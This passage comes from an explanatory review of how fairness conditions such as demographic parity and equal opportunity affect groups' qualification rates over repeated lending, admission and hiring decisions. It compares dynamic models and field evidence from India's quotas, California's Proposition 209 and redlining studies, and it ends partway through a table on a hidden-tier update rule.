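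Zhang and colleagues found no general result for such mixed cases, in which small changes to the probabilities or scores can reverse the conclusion. The example suggests that this is because a real bank can't pick out the unqualified people in group B. If it lowers the group's cut-off, it admits both qualified and unqualified people, and in a mixed case their qualification rates move in opposite directions.

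Both groups in the table respond the same way, and each of the three factors is below one, so the gap eventually vanishes under all three policies and parity changes only how long this takes. With extra loans in group B, the gap falls below one point after four rounds instead of ten if the leg-up effect dominates, and after seven instead of five if lack of motivation does. Speed matters because chance keeps opening new gaps between small groups, as *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* shows, and each gap does more harm the longer it takes to close.

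### Groups that respond differently

If the qualification rates have only one equilibrium and settle there, a gap can last only if the groups differ in something other than their starting rates. Zhang and colleagues consider two such differences. They assume a single equilibrium in each case, which is guaranteed if decisions change people's prospects only a little.

In Theorem 4, the groups have the same distribution of scores among equally qualified people but different transition probabilities. The paper's example is college admission, where richer applicants can afford to do more to improve their test scores after a rejection. If the leg-up effect dominates in both groups, demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the lasting gap or leave it unchanged. If lack of motivation dominates, both conditions widen the gap or leave it unchanged, and in either case the group that was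 behind stays behind.

The bank's cut-offs explain the result. With no fairness condition, the bank sets a higher cut-off for the less qualified group, because a person with a middling score in that group is more likely to be unqualified. Both fairness conditions make the bank lower that group's cut-off and raise the other group's. The lower cut-off helps the less qualified group if acceptance helps people. If acceptance discourages them, the lower cut-off leaves the group less qualified than the stricter one would. For the same reason, Raab and Liu's feedback control sets a higher cut-off for the less qualified group.

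The earlier example produces a lasting gap if qualified people in group B who get loans stay qualified 10 percentage points less often than those in group A, with everything else unchanged. With the leg-up numbers, group A settles at 67% qualified and group B at 50%. Parity through extra loans raises group B to 57%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 10. With the other set of numbers, group A settles at 40% and group B at 33%, and parity lowers group B to 32%, so the gap widens.

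Zhang and colleagues also tested the theorem with randomly chosen probabilities. They reported nine cases where lack of motivation dominated and nine where the leg-up effect did. In the first nine, parity widened the lasting gap by 10% to 52%, with a median of 27%. In the other nine, it narrowed the gap by 2% to 41%, with a median of 9%. Equal opportunity moved the gap in the same direction as parity in all 18 cases, but by less. So even when the leg-up effect dominates, as supporters of parity expect, parity may leave most of the gap in place if the groups respond differently.

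Parity does much better when the difference between the groups lies in their scores. In Theorem 5, both groups have the same transition probabilities, and qualified people have the same spread of scores in both, but unqualified people in group B tend to score lower than unqualified people in group A. The leg-up effect dominates, and the bank gains enough from a qualified borrower, relative to what it loses on an unqualified one, to lend fairly freely. Group B then ends up less qualified because its unqualified members are easier to recognise, so fewer of them mistakenly get loans that could help them become qualified.

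Equal opportunity always narrows the qualification gap without reversing it. Parity either narrows the gap or reverses it, putting group A behind. In nine random cases, the gap ranged from 0.2 to 26 points without any fairness condition. It reached 17 points under equal opportunity but stayed below 0.2 points under parity. Parity put group A behind in five of the nine cases, but by less than 0.1 points.

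Parity can also create a gap between groups that would become equally qualified without any fairness condition. By Theorem 3, both fairness conditions preserve this equality if the groups' scores are spread in the same way, and destroy it if the spreads differ. When they differ, the bank can recognise qualified people more easily in one group, so it would prefer to accept different shares of the two groups even at equal qualification rates. Parity forces it to shift both cut-offs, and the groups' qualification rates move apart. It should be rare for groups with different spreads to become equally qualified without a fairness condition, because their responses would have to offset the difference in their scores exactly. Zhang and colleagues also consider lasting inequality the more common case.

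### When no cut-off can make the groups equal

Proposition 2 sets a limit on what an institution can achieve through its decisions alone. If the leg-up effect dominates, a group's qualification rate settles at its highest level when the bank lends to everybody and at its lowest when it lends to nobody:

highest rate = T01 / (T01 + 1 − T11), lowest rate = T00 / (T00 + 1 − T10).

If lack of motivation dominates, a group's qualification rate is lowest when the bank lends to everybody and highest when it lends to nobody. The bank can bring the group to any rate in between by choosing its cut-offs. A threshold policy can therefore make two groups' rates equal if and only if their ranges overlap.

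In one illustration, Zhang and colleagues use probabilities that let the first group's qualification rate range from 44% to 83% and the second group's from 17% to 62.5%. The groups' rates can be equal anywhere from 44% to 62.5%. If loans helped the second group less, so that only 20% of its unqualified borrowers became qualified and 60% of its qualified borrowers stayed so, its highest rate would be 33%. The bank could then lend to everyone in the second group and no one in the first, and the first group would still have the higher rate.

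Even where the ranges overlap, equalising the groups generally requires separate cut-offs that violate parity and equal opportunity along the way. Zhang and colleagues prove that an institution that has to satisfy one of these conditions in every round can still raise both groups' final qualification rates if it gives up some of its current gain. It does this by lowering both cut-offs if the leg-up effect dominates, or by raising both if lack of motivation does. Raising any of the transition probabilities, for example by training borrowers or advising people after a refusal, also makes a group more qualified. This is the only remedy in the model for groups whose ranges don't overlap.

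### Simulations with credit and reoffending data

In the FICO data, 76% of white people and 34% of black people counted as able to repay. Zhang and colleagues started from these rates, set the population at 12% black and 88% white, and assumed that the leg-up effect dominates. In one set of simulations, both races had the same transition probabilities, with T00 at 0.1, T11 at 0.9, and T10 and T01 ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

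Parity generally brought the two groups to nearly equal repayment rates, whatever the values of T10 and T01. Equal opportunity did so only if people who were able to repay usually stayed able after a refusal. If T10 was low, equal opportunity made inequality worse as T01 rose. This differs from Theorem 5, where equal opportunity always helps, but the theorem assumes that qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In these data, creditworthy black people score lower than creditworthy white people. When Zhang and colleagues gave black borrowers lower transition probabilities than white borrowers, the gap grew.

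These results favour parity, but they start from the assumption that a loan makes a person more creditworthy, which itself favours parity. The data supplied the starting rates and the spread of scores, but they don't show whether that assumption is true.

A second set of simulations used the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. Here the "qualified" are people who will reoffend and "acceptance" means jail, so society wants a low qualification rate. At the start, 52% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of changing the cut-off for the population as a whole, without any fairness condition.

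When jail made people less likely to reoffend, jailing more of them lowered the reoffending rate in every simulation that converged. When jail made them more likely to reoffend, jailing fewer lowered the rate in 99% of the simulations that converged. When jail had mixed effects, jailing more people or fewer could raise or lower the rate.

In simulations where jail reduced reoffending, the rate never settled for 29% of the 125 sets of probabilities and kept alternating between two values. A higher cut-off reduced this share to 12%, and a lower one increased it to 36%. The rate did not alternate in any simulation where jail increased reoffending.

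A crude lending example shows how swings arise. Suppose people who get a loan have a 20% chance of being qualified in the next round, and people who are refused one have an 80% chance. The bank lends to everybody in a group if more than half of the group is qualified, and otherwise to nobody. Group A starts at 60% qualified, gets loans and falls to 20%. The bank then refuses it, and it rises to 80%. Group B starts at 30%, is refused and rises to 80%, then gets loans and falls to 20%. After the first round, the groups are always 60 points apart and change places every round, although both respond to loans and refusals in the same way.

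Parity would close the qualification gap in one round, because qualification here depends only on the last decision, and groups with equal acceptance rates become equally qualified. Both groups' qualification rates would then rise and fall together. So parity can help even where acceptance discourages people. Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out, because it compares equilibria. Zhang and colleagues note that their conditions guarantee a single equilibrium but not that the groups reach it.

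### Lending beyond the point where it helps

A loan can also hurt the person who gets it. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default subtracts 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank usually needs a higher chance of repayment to make a profit. It needs 80% if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and 91% if a default costs ten times as much. If it lends only to maximize profit, such a bank turns down some people whom a loan would help, but it never lowers a group's average score.

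Liu and colleagues' outcome curve shows how a group's average score changes as the bank lends to a larger share of the group, starting with the highest scorers. For example, a group of 100 people might include 10 with a 95% chance of repaying, 20 with an 85% chance, 30 with a 50% chance and 40 with a 20% chance.

| Share of the group with loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +6.4 |
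| 30% | +14.6 |
| 52% | +6.4 |
| 60% | +3.4 |
| 70% | −7.1 |

The curve rises as long as the next borrower is likely enough to repay. It peaks at 30%, then falls and crosses zero at about 63%. Beyond 63%, lending lowers the group's average score, which Liu and colleagues call "active harm". They use "relative harm" for cases where the group does worse than it would have under a bank that only maximised its profit.

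How much parity can help depends on how much the bank loses on a default relative to what it gains on a repaid loan. If that ratio is ten to one, the bank would lend to 10% of this group on its own, so any share between 10% and 52% is an improvement. If it is four to one, the bank already lends at the peak, and any extra loan does relative harm.

The size of the disadvantaged group matters too. Under parity the bank accepts both groups at the same rate, which it chooses mostly to suit the larger one. If the disadvantaged group is large, this rate stays near the one the group would have had without parity. If the group is very small, the rate is close to what suits the other group, and may be far beyond the peak of the disadvantaged group's outcome curve. Liu and colleagues prove that parity can do better than profit maximisation for groups of intermediate size, and that it can do active harm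 to small enough groups.

Equal opportunity can go wrong in the same way, but it can also do the opposite and reduce loans to the disadvantaged group. For example, suppose 30 of the 100 people in one group have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 5% chance. In a second group of 100, 60 people have a 95% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. A bank that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment lends to the 30 and the 60. It reaches 89% of the people who would repay in the first group but only 67% in the second, where they are harder to tell from the rest. Equal opportunity requires these percentages to match, and the cheapest way for the bank to do that is to turn away about 7 of the 30 borrowers in the first group, which was already getting fewer loans.

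Liu and colleagues tested the curve on the FICO data, with black people as 18% of the population. Parity lowered black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity did not lower it in either case. In the first case, the policy that gave black borrowers the most loans therefore had the worst effect on them. This result depended on the bank's costs, which have nothing to do with fairness.

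If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, and a condition that increases lending is more likely to help. A bank that knew the outcome curve wouldn't need a fairness condition. It could decide how much profit to give up and move the disadvantaged group as close to the curve's peak as that amount allowed. In the example, a bank with ten-to-one losses would stop lending once it reached 30% of the group.

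Jabbari and Wang cite Liu and colleagues' paper for the effects of "repeatedly enforcing" fairness conditions, but the paper covers only one round. Liu and colleagues thought that over longer periods, changes in the economy might matter more than the bank's decisions. The harm they describe is a fall in one group's average score, which doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. Their model also assumes that being refused changes nothing on average, so it leaves out the harm that worried Paaßen and colleagues, where people fall behind because nobody accepts them.

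### Extra acceptances and extra refusals

Whether parity leads to over-lending depends on how the institution chooses to reach it. Mouzannar and colleagues show that the choice depends on the relative size of the groups as well as on gains and losses. An institution accepts unqualified people from the disadvantaged group if

advantaged group's share × gain from a qualified person ≥ disadvantaged group's share × loss from an unqualified person.

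If the advantaged group makes up 82% of applicants, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation, the institution prefers to accept extra people from the disadvantaged group as long as an unqualified person costs it less than about 4.6 times what a qualified one brings in. Above that ratio, it refuses qualified people from the advantaged group instead. In the simulation, parity did harm at a ratio of four, which is below this limit, but not at a ratio of ten, which is above it. The two models differ in other ways, but both suggest that when the disadvantaged group is small, equal acceptance is more likely to lead the institution to over-accept its members than to refuse qualified people from the other group.

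People in this model respond to acceptance rates in their own group, whereas people in Zhang and colleagues' model respond to the decisions about themselves. This model can therefore include discouragement that spreads through a group. Parity can then prevent an equality that would have arisen on its own.

Suppose that in each round 10% of a group's qualified people stop being qualified. An unqualified person has a 30% chance of becoming qualified, but this chance drops by one percentage point for every 1% of the group that is accepted without being qualified. If the institution accepts exactly the qualified people, group A, which starts at 60% qualified, and group B, which starts at 30%, both settle at 75%. If the institution instead equalizes acceptance rates by accepting more people from group B, 30% of that group is accepted without being qualified in the first round, so the chance of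 becoming qualified falls to zero. The qualified share of group B drops to 27% and then 24%, and the institution has to accept more and more unqualified people to maintain parity. Eventually no one in group B is qualified, while group A still reaches 75%.

The outcome depends heavily on how strong the discouragement is. If the chance drops by only half a point for every 1%, both groups still reach 75% under parity, though group B takes longer. If the institution instead achieves parity by refusing qualified members of group A, no unqualified person is accepted, and both groups reach 75% as quickly as they would without the rule. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that such refusals never prevent groups from becoming equal if they would have become equal without the rule.

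Achieving parity through extra acceptances can benefit the institution if it speeds up convergence enough. In the first response of the one-round example, where acceptance helps people become qualified, the gaps over all rounds add up to 100 points without parity and 50 with it. For every 100 members of group B, parity therefore adds 50 acceptances of qualified people over time and 50 of unqualified people. The institution gains overall if it gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one. A lender that loses six times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan would lose heavily.

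Mouzannar and colleagues think that an institution that only maximises its own gain will more often fail to make groups equal, because there are several equilibria. Suppose any group with a qualification rate above 50% rises to 80%, and any group below 50% sinks to 20%. Group A, starting at 60%, ends at 80%, and group B, starting at 30%, ends at 20%. If the institution equalises acceptance rates by refusing qualified members of group A, it treats group B as before, so group B still sinks to 20%. Group A's acceptance rate is limited to group B's qualification rate, so group A sinks to 20% too. The groups are then equal, but group A and the institution are worse off, and group B's qualification rate is no higher than it would have been without parity.

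With extra acceptances, group A is treated as before and ends at 80%. If the groups become equal, both end at 80%, which is the best result for everyone. But they may stay unequal, as in the example with discouragement.

Their paper includes one observed case of two groups becoming equally qualified. In 1967, 13% of American men aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree, compared with 8% of women. By 2015 the figures were 32% and 33%. They mention Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, as one reported reason, along with the removal of quotas that had kept women out. This is evidence that a gap can close within two generations as both groups improve. It is weak evidence about parity, since the law removed barriers and didn't require colleges to admit equal shares of men and women.

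### Why the models disagree

The models don't contradict one another, because they address different questions about how people respond and even differ in what changes. Jabbari and Wang point out that in Liu and colleagues' model, people's scores change while the chance of success at each score stays fixed, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model, people's qualifications change while the distribution of scores among qualified people and among unqualified people stays fixed. A default can therefore harm a borrower directly in Liu and colleagues' model, while in Zhang and colleagues' model a loan to someone who can't repay harms the group only if it makes people less likely to be qualified later.

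None of the papers estimated its response rule from people's actual behaviour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that a small change in them can reverse a conclusion. The most helpful study would compare initially equally qualified people who differ only in whether an institution accepted them. If those it accepted are more likely to be qualified later, the case for parity is much stronger, although discouragement among their peers could still outweigh the benefit.

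| Model | How people respond | What parity does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paaßen and colleagues | Acceptance raises a person's score, whatever happens next | Closes the gap | Equal acceptance rates bring equal gains |
| Zhang and colleagues, leg-up | Accepted people are more likely to be qualified later | Narrows a lasting gap when only the responses differ; can reverse it when only the scores differ | More people in the group that is behind get the benefit of acceptance |
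| Zhang and colleagues, lack of motivation | Accepted people are less likely to be qualified later | Widens a lasting gap when only the responses differ | More people in the group that is behind become complacent |
| Liu and colleagues | Repayment raises a score, default lowers it, refusal has no effect | Raises or lowers the disadvantaged group's average score in one round | The extra borrowers may be likely to repay or likely to default |
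| Mouzannar and colleagues, extra refusals | People respond to acceptance rates in their own group | Closes the gap from almost any start, sometimes at a lower level | The advantaged group follows the other group's path |
| Mouzannar and colleagues, extra acceptances | The same | Closes the gap at the higher level, or leaves it open | Unqualified people may learn from acceptance or lose their reason to qualify |
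| Coate and Loury | People invest if the reward for being qualified exceeds the cost | Removes a stereotype or makes it permanent | A lower standard can reduce the reward |
| Raab and Liu | People copy peers in their own group who seem to do well | Widens the gap in the main simulation | Unqualified people who get loans seem to prosper |

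## What field studies show about how people respond

Governments have introduced and abolished quotas often enough for economists to measure some of the responses that the models assume. People can respond before selection by putting more or less effort into becoming qualified, as in Coate and Loury's model. They can also change after selection, because they learn something in a job or at university or because a refusal holds them back. Zhang and colleagues' transition probabilities describe these later changes. A quota could discourage preparation and still help the people admitted under it, so the two kinds of response need separate evidence.

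### Preparing for a lower bar

A preference for one group gives some of its members more reason to prepare and others less. Suppose a university lowers its cut-off for group B from 70 marks to 60. A student in the group who can reach 65 with hard work had no chance before and now has a reason to study. Another student, who would get 72 with hard work and 62 without it, no longer needs to work hard to get in. The effect on the group's average mark depends on how many students are in each position, and a group that is behind is likely to have more students like the first.

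In *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) ran a randomised field experiment in which they paid students according to their rank in a mathematics exam and tracked how much they practised on a mathematics website. When the payments favoured disadvantaged students, most of those students studied more and did better in the exam. The most able of them did worse, but the group's average rose, and the results suggested that such a preference can narrow the achievement gap.

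This counts against the view that easier acceptance discourages a whole group. But the experiment couldn't have produced a patronising equilibrium, because the exam alone decided the outcome and nobody had to guess who had studied. In Coate and Loury's model, employers do have to guess, and their low opinion of a group helps keep its members from investing.

Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, looked for the same response among real applicants. The Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Grutter v. Bollinger* brought affirmative action back in three states where it had been illegal. In national data on the SAT, an admissions test, they found positive effects on both minority and white students. In Texas, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The gains among minority students came mainly from the top half of the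 test-score distribution, where the ruling most increased the reward for studying. These students may have been close to the admission threshold at a selective university, whereas the ablest students in the experiment could perhaps have won without extra work.

The change in Texas was limited, however, because only the University of Texas at Austin went back to considering race, as *The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education* (Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim, 2024) points out. A state law also gave the top tenth of each high school's class automatic admission to any public university, so some of the strongest minority students already had a place. The paper also cites work by Kate Antonovics and Ben Backes, who found little evidence that bans on affirmative action changed students' effort before college. The American findings therefore range from no clear response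 to a positive one.

### Reserved jobs and schooling in India

In 1993 India's federal government reserved 27% of its jobs for the Other Backward Classes (OBCs), castes better off than those at the bottom of the hierarchy but worse off than the upper castes. The jobs required anything from basic literacy to a university degree, and the Supreme Court did not let the government relax these requirements for groups with reserved jobs.

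*Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?* (Khanna, 2020) used a 2000 national survey of about 540,000 people to compare those who were under 18 in 1993, and could still change their schooling, with those who were too old to do so. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group a policy targets. By this measure, young OBC members gained about 0.8 years of schooling. In the simplest version, older OBC members had 1.2 fewer years of schooling than everyone else in the sample, and younger ones had 0.4 fewer.

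Some of the younger people were still studying in 2000, which makes any gap in years of schooling look smaller. The government was also building schools and hiring teachers at the time. But neither is as likely to explain the narrowing, because Khanna found nothing comparable for Muslims or poor upper-caste Hindus, who had no reserved jobs. The gain among better-off OBC families, whom the Supreme Court had excluded from the quota, was less than half the gain among other OBC families.

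The size of the effect is still surprising. Public-sector jobs of all kinds made up only 2.5% of jobs in India in 2000, so the quota can't have changed most students' prospects much. Khanna's explanation is that these jobs were unusually attractive and the media covered the policy intensively.

A second comparison used the state of Haryana, which scored castes on a 60-point index of disadvantage and reserved jobs and college places for those scoring above 30. Students from castes just above the cutoff gained 1.2 years of schooling compared with those just below it. Other policies that affected all castes alike would not produce this gap, but the comparison relies on 27 castes in one state.

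Khanna also compared states by the size of their quotas relative to the OBC share of the population. A ratio of one reserves places for the group in proportion to its population, which is roughly what demographic parity requires. The ratio was 0.32 in Madhya Pradesh and 1.47 in Karnataka. Schooling rose more where the ratio was higher, but each increase in the ratio added less than the one before. Khanna suggests, citing Coate and Loury for the reason, that a very large quota might reduce schooling. This remains a conjecture, because the effect he estimates levels off but does not decline.

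The educational requirements probably explain why the quota worked. In Coate and Loury's model, a quota can shrink the reward for becoming qualified because employers end up promoting unqualified people. In India, nobody without the required certificate could get the job, with or without the quota, so the quota could only increase the reward for getting the certificate. If it raised a certificate holder's chance from 4% to 6%, for example, the reward would grow by half. The Indian result supports Hu and Chen's design, in which firms lower the bar for training but never hire anyone untrained. It doesn't show how people would respond to a quota where the institution can't verify what they have done.

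Even with fixed requirements, a quota could lead some students to leave school earlier and settle for reserved lower-level jobs. But Khanna found that, on the whole, fewer people stopped at primary school or before and more finished secondary school or college. In *Affirmative action, education and gender*, Cassan (2019) likewise found that India's policies for the Scheduled Castes, who are worse off than OBCs, raised literacy and secondary schooling. According to Khanna, only men gained from those policies, which were a bundle of preferences, making it hard to isolate the effect of quotas.

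### California after Proposition 209

Critics of affirmative action argue that students admitted with weaker records struggle among better-prepared classmates and would do better at a less selective university (the mismatch hypothesis). In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this would mean that acceptance makes an unqualified person less likely to become qualified (T01 is below T00), because the work is too hard rather than because the person becomes complacent.

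Proposition 209 created a natural experiment in 1998, when it ended racial preferences at California's public universities. Until then, the University of California had used a policy close to the group-specific thresholds in the models. It scored applicants on an index of school grades and test scores, with a maximum of 8,000. Berkeley, its most selective campus, guaranteed admission to everyone above a cut-off such as 7,150, but set a lower one, such as 6,500, for black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Admissions staff read applications below the applicant's cut-off and rejected most of those far below it.

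*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) uses data on all California freshman applicants to the university between 1994 and 2002, including those who went elsewhere. The data cover degrees from nearly all American colleges, and wages in California up to 2017. The table shows how these minority applicants' outcomes changed after the ban, relative to white and Asian applicants with similar grades and scores. Most estimates compare applicants from 1998 and 1999 with those from the two years before.

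| Outcome | Change relative to white and Asian applicants |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, Los Angeles or San Diego | −7.6 points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, all applicants | between −1.7 and +0.3 points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, least prepared quarter | −4.3 points |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | −1.0 point |
| Graduate degree | −1.3 points |
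| Average annual wages between ages 24 and 34 | −5% |

After the ban, degree completion fell most among the least prepared quarter of minority applicants, and their wages fell by a larger percentage than those of better-prepared minority applicants. The mismatch hypothesis predicts that the ban would help this group most, so the results favour the leg-up effect. The harm to students who lost a place was probably much greater than these averages, which include many applicants whose choice of university didn't change. Dividing the wage loss by the 7.6% who lost places at the top three campuses wouldn't measure that harm, because many of those students moved to the next tier of universities and displaced other minority applicants, who moved down in turn.

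The wage result is less secure than the results on degrees. Minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to those of other applicants before the ban. To account for this, Bleemer ranked each minority applicant's wage among the wages of college-educated Californians from the same ethnic groups. This removed the earlier trend and left a drop of about one percentile, or roughly $1,940 a year. The drop appeared only among Hispanic applicants. Black applicants had similar declines in university quality and degrees, but Bleemer found no evidence that their average wages fell.

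White and Asian applicants may have gained from the ban, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. Bleemer estimates that their gains could account for up to a fifth of each effect. This matters for measuring how much the ban harmed minority applicants, but less for the dispute over parity, because gains by white and Asian applicants also widen the gap between groups.

The ban also discouraged people from applying. The university received about 1,200 fewer applications a year from black and Hispanic students, and nearly 80% of the missing applicants would probably have been admitted to at least one campus. An institution that studied only its own applicants would overlook them. Their absence could also distort Bleemer's comparison, although the results barely changed when he controlled for family background and for application rates at each high school.

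### Findings that disagree

*Affirmative action and university fit*, an earlier paper on the same university, reached a different conclusion. Graduation rates among minority students rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. According to the paper, some campuses are better at graduating well-prepared students and others at graduating less-prepared ones, and matching students to campuses better accounts for 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points. By that estimate, most of the rise had other causes.

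Bleemer replies that the paper had only coarse data on grades and test scores. Minority students admitted after the ban had higher scores than those admitted before it, so a rise in the graduation rate could reflect better preparation. Bleemer finds that the apparent improvement disappears with exact grades and scores. This reply is persuasive. Following all applicants is also a better test than following only those who enrolled, because it includes the people whom the ban shut out.

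Antman and colleagues studied affirmative action bans in Texas, California, Washington and Florida, using census surveys of adults aged 25 to 51. They compared people old enough to have applied to college before their state's ban with younger people, and with people born in states without a ban. College completion among Hispanic women fell by 4 percentage points, their earnings by 8.1% and their employment by 3.6 percentage points. White women's earnings rose by 3.3%. For men the effects were small or uncertain, though black men's earnings and employment showed some signs of improving, as the mismatch hypothesis would predict.

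Something besides university admissions probably contributed to the loss for Hispanic women. The loss is an average over all working Hispanic women born in those states, most of whom would never have attended a selective public university, yet it is larger than the 5% that Bleemer found among people who had applied to one. The estimates also differ between states, and the one for Hispanic women's earnings in Texas is positive.

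The findings are more mixed for people who lose places to a preference. White and Asian applicants whose scores fell just short of Berkeley's automatic cut-off in 1996 and 1997 eventually did about as well as those just above it, though Bleemer's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a loss. In India, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that engineering colleges' quotas benefited the lower-caste students who got in, but the upper-caste students they displaced lost more. At a Brazilian university that reserved 45% of places for black and low-income students, those who narrowly got in later earned 14% more, but Antman and colleagues report that other students in the same programmes lost a similar amount.

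In Paaßen and colleagues' model, moving a place from one group to another leaves the total score unchanged. Bleemer's results suggest that the total can rise, and the Indian results suggest that it can fall. But in all three countries, people admitted through the preference gained on average, which is the most important assumption in the case for parity.

### When the obligation ends

Hu and Chen's argument requires that the groups stay equal after the government withdraws the parity rule. The best evidence on withdrawal comes from American employers. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring, and firms come under such rules and leave them at different times. Conrad Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used these differences in timing to track the black share of employees at individual workplaces. Five years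 after a workplace first came under the rules, the share had risen by 0.8 percentage points on average. It kept growing at a similar rate after the rules stopped applying.

In a patronising equilibrium, the share should have dropped, because employers would have gone back to refusing people they had promoted only to meet the quota. Miller's result is therefore evidence against Coate and Loury's pessimistic case, at least for mild rules like these, which set goals instead of fixed quotas.

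Miller's finding gives less support to Hu and Chen's mechanism, because Miller attributes part of the lasting effect to employers, who learned to screen applicants better. Suppose a firm recognises 80% of qualified white applicants but only 50% of qualified black ones. If the rules lead it to recognise 80% of both, it will hire more black workers even after the rules end, although nobody has become more qualified.

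The University of California, by contrast, gave preferences for 34 years from 1964, and when they stopped, minority enrolment at its most selective campuses fell immediately. The preferences were still far from unnecessary. In 1994 and 1995, minority applicants to Berkeley with index scores between 6,000 and 7,100 were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than others with the same scores. However, this isn't a full test of Hu and Chen's theory, because their rule covers every route into skilled work, and a few selective campuses can do little about the schools their applicants come from.

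President Trump revoked the 1965 order in January 2025, which released all contractors at once. Their subsequent hiring will provide evidence about withdrawal on a much larger scale, but it will be hard to interpret because the same administration has also pressed companies to end diversity programmes they adopted voluntarily.

### Neighbourhoods marked as bad risks

The closest evidence on lending concerns neighbourhoods. In the 1930s the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 American cities by their risk to lenders and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared areas on either side of the boundaries between grades. In later decades, the side with the worse grade had lower home ownership, house values and rents, and greater racial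 segregation.

The agency often drew its boundaries where neighbourhoods already differed, so Aaronson and colleagues compared them with other boundaries that had similar differences but the same grade on both sides. They also compared cities just above and below 40,000 inhabitants, since the agency mapped only the larger ones, and reached broadly similar conclusions. In a later study with Martha Stinson, they traced children from the 1940 census into adulthood. Those who had lived on the lower-graded side of a boundary got less education and earned less.

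Liu and colleagues' main model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's credit score unchanged on average. If the maps did restrict credit, these findings contradict that assumption and support Paaßen and colleagues' model, in which people fall behind because nobody accepts them. The findings can't separate T00 and T10, the two probabilities that follow a refusal, because the maps gave the same grade to creditworthy and uncreditworthy families in the same street. The findings may also exaggerate the effect of refusing one person, because when lenders avoid a whole area, house prices fall for everyone who lives there, including people who never ask for a loan.

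Historians of the period dispute that the maps restricted credit at all. Price Fishback and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation lent widely in poor urban neighbourhoods and to black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration did exclude such neighbourhoods, but it began doing so before the maps existed and changed little afterwards. If they are right, the differences at the boundaries need another explanation, and the evidence about refused credit is much weaker than the evidence about university places.

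### No long-run study of a classifier in use

No published study appears to have tracked groups' qualification rates under an automated classifier that an institution was using. Zezulka and Genin simulated a policy on old records of the Swiss unemployed. Berkeley's index comes closest, since a formula and two cut-offs decided about half of the university's admissions. But Bleemer measured what happened to the applicants, not whether the next generation of applicants was better or worse prepared.

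People may respond differently to a classifier than to a quota. India's reservations were widely publicized, so families could plan their children's schooling around them, but a bank's applicants rarely learn that it has moved its cut-off. A change they don't know about can't affect how they prepare, although a loan or a refusal still affects them afterwards. Studies of what happens after selection are therefore more relevant to a secret classifier than studies of incentives are.

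Raab and Liu's borrowers also can't see the rule, and they learn by watching their neighbours. Parity fails in the main simulation because people stop trying to qualify when unqualified neighbours get loans and seem to prosper. None of these field studies tests whether people respond that way. The nearest evidence is on role models. Khanna notes that American research gives little support to the idea that minority students work harder after seeing their peers benefit from affirmative action. That casts some doubt on imitation as a general account, but imitating a friend's effort at school may be very different from imitating how a neighbour handles money.

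The outcomes in these studies also measure qualification only indirectly. A year of schooling may lead to a certificate without adding much skill. A Berkeley graduate may earn more because employers value the university's name, not because acceptance made the graduate more able. Bleemer found that the ban had no visible effect on how well minority students did in introductory science courses or on whether they continued with them, so the lower wages don't seem to come from a change in what students learned in those courses.

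Few studies last long enough to show where a population settles. Khanna's survey took place seven years after the reservations began, and Bleemer's wage records end 16 years after application. In the earlier example where acceptance helps people and parity works through extra loans, the gap takes four rounds to fall below one percentage point, which is 40 years if a round lasts ten years. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions extended California's experiment to the whole country. The first students admitted under it started in 2024, so most will graduate in 2028 at the earliest, and economists won't have wage records as long as Bleemer's until about 2040.

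## Whether the hidden variable can be known

The field studies measured schooling, degrees and wages because nobody can observe qualification itself. An institution that wants to make groups equally qualified has the same problem in every round. Raab and Liu's feedback control, for example, sets each group's cut-off from the current qualification gap. A bank that misjudges the gap will choose the wrong cut-offs and won't know whether the policy is working.

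### A hidden tier behind the credit record

In *Tier Balancing*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume that everyone has a "tier", an unobservable number between 0 and 1. In lending, the tier represents socio-economic status and is also the person's chance of repaying a loan. They introduced K-step tier balancing, which requires this hidden cause to be independent of group after K rounds of decisions. This is stricter than requiring a qualification gap of zero, because the two groups must have the same distribution of tiers, not just the same average.

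The causal graph has an arrow from tier to repayment. Observed features such as income may depend on tier, group or both. The bank can't see the tier, so it decides from group and features. A person's next tier depends on the present one, the decision and whether the person would repay. The direction of the arrows matters because a rise in socio-economic status can raise income, but falsifying the income on a form doesn't make someone more able to repay.

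The update rule (Equation 3) is

next tier = tier × [1 + α_D × (2D − 1) + α_Y × (2Y − 1)], or 1 if the result is higher.

D is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and Y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if not. α_D and α_Y, each below one half, set how strongly the decision and the repayment matter. With α_D at 0.1 and α_Y at 0.2, a person with a tier of 0.5 moves to one of four values.

| | Would repay | Would default |
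|---|---|---|
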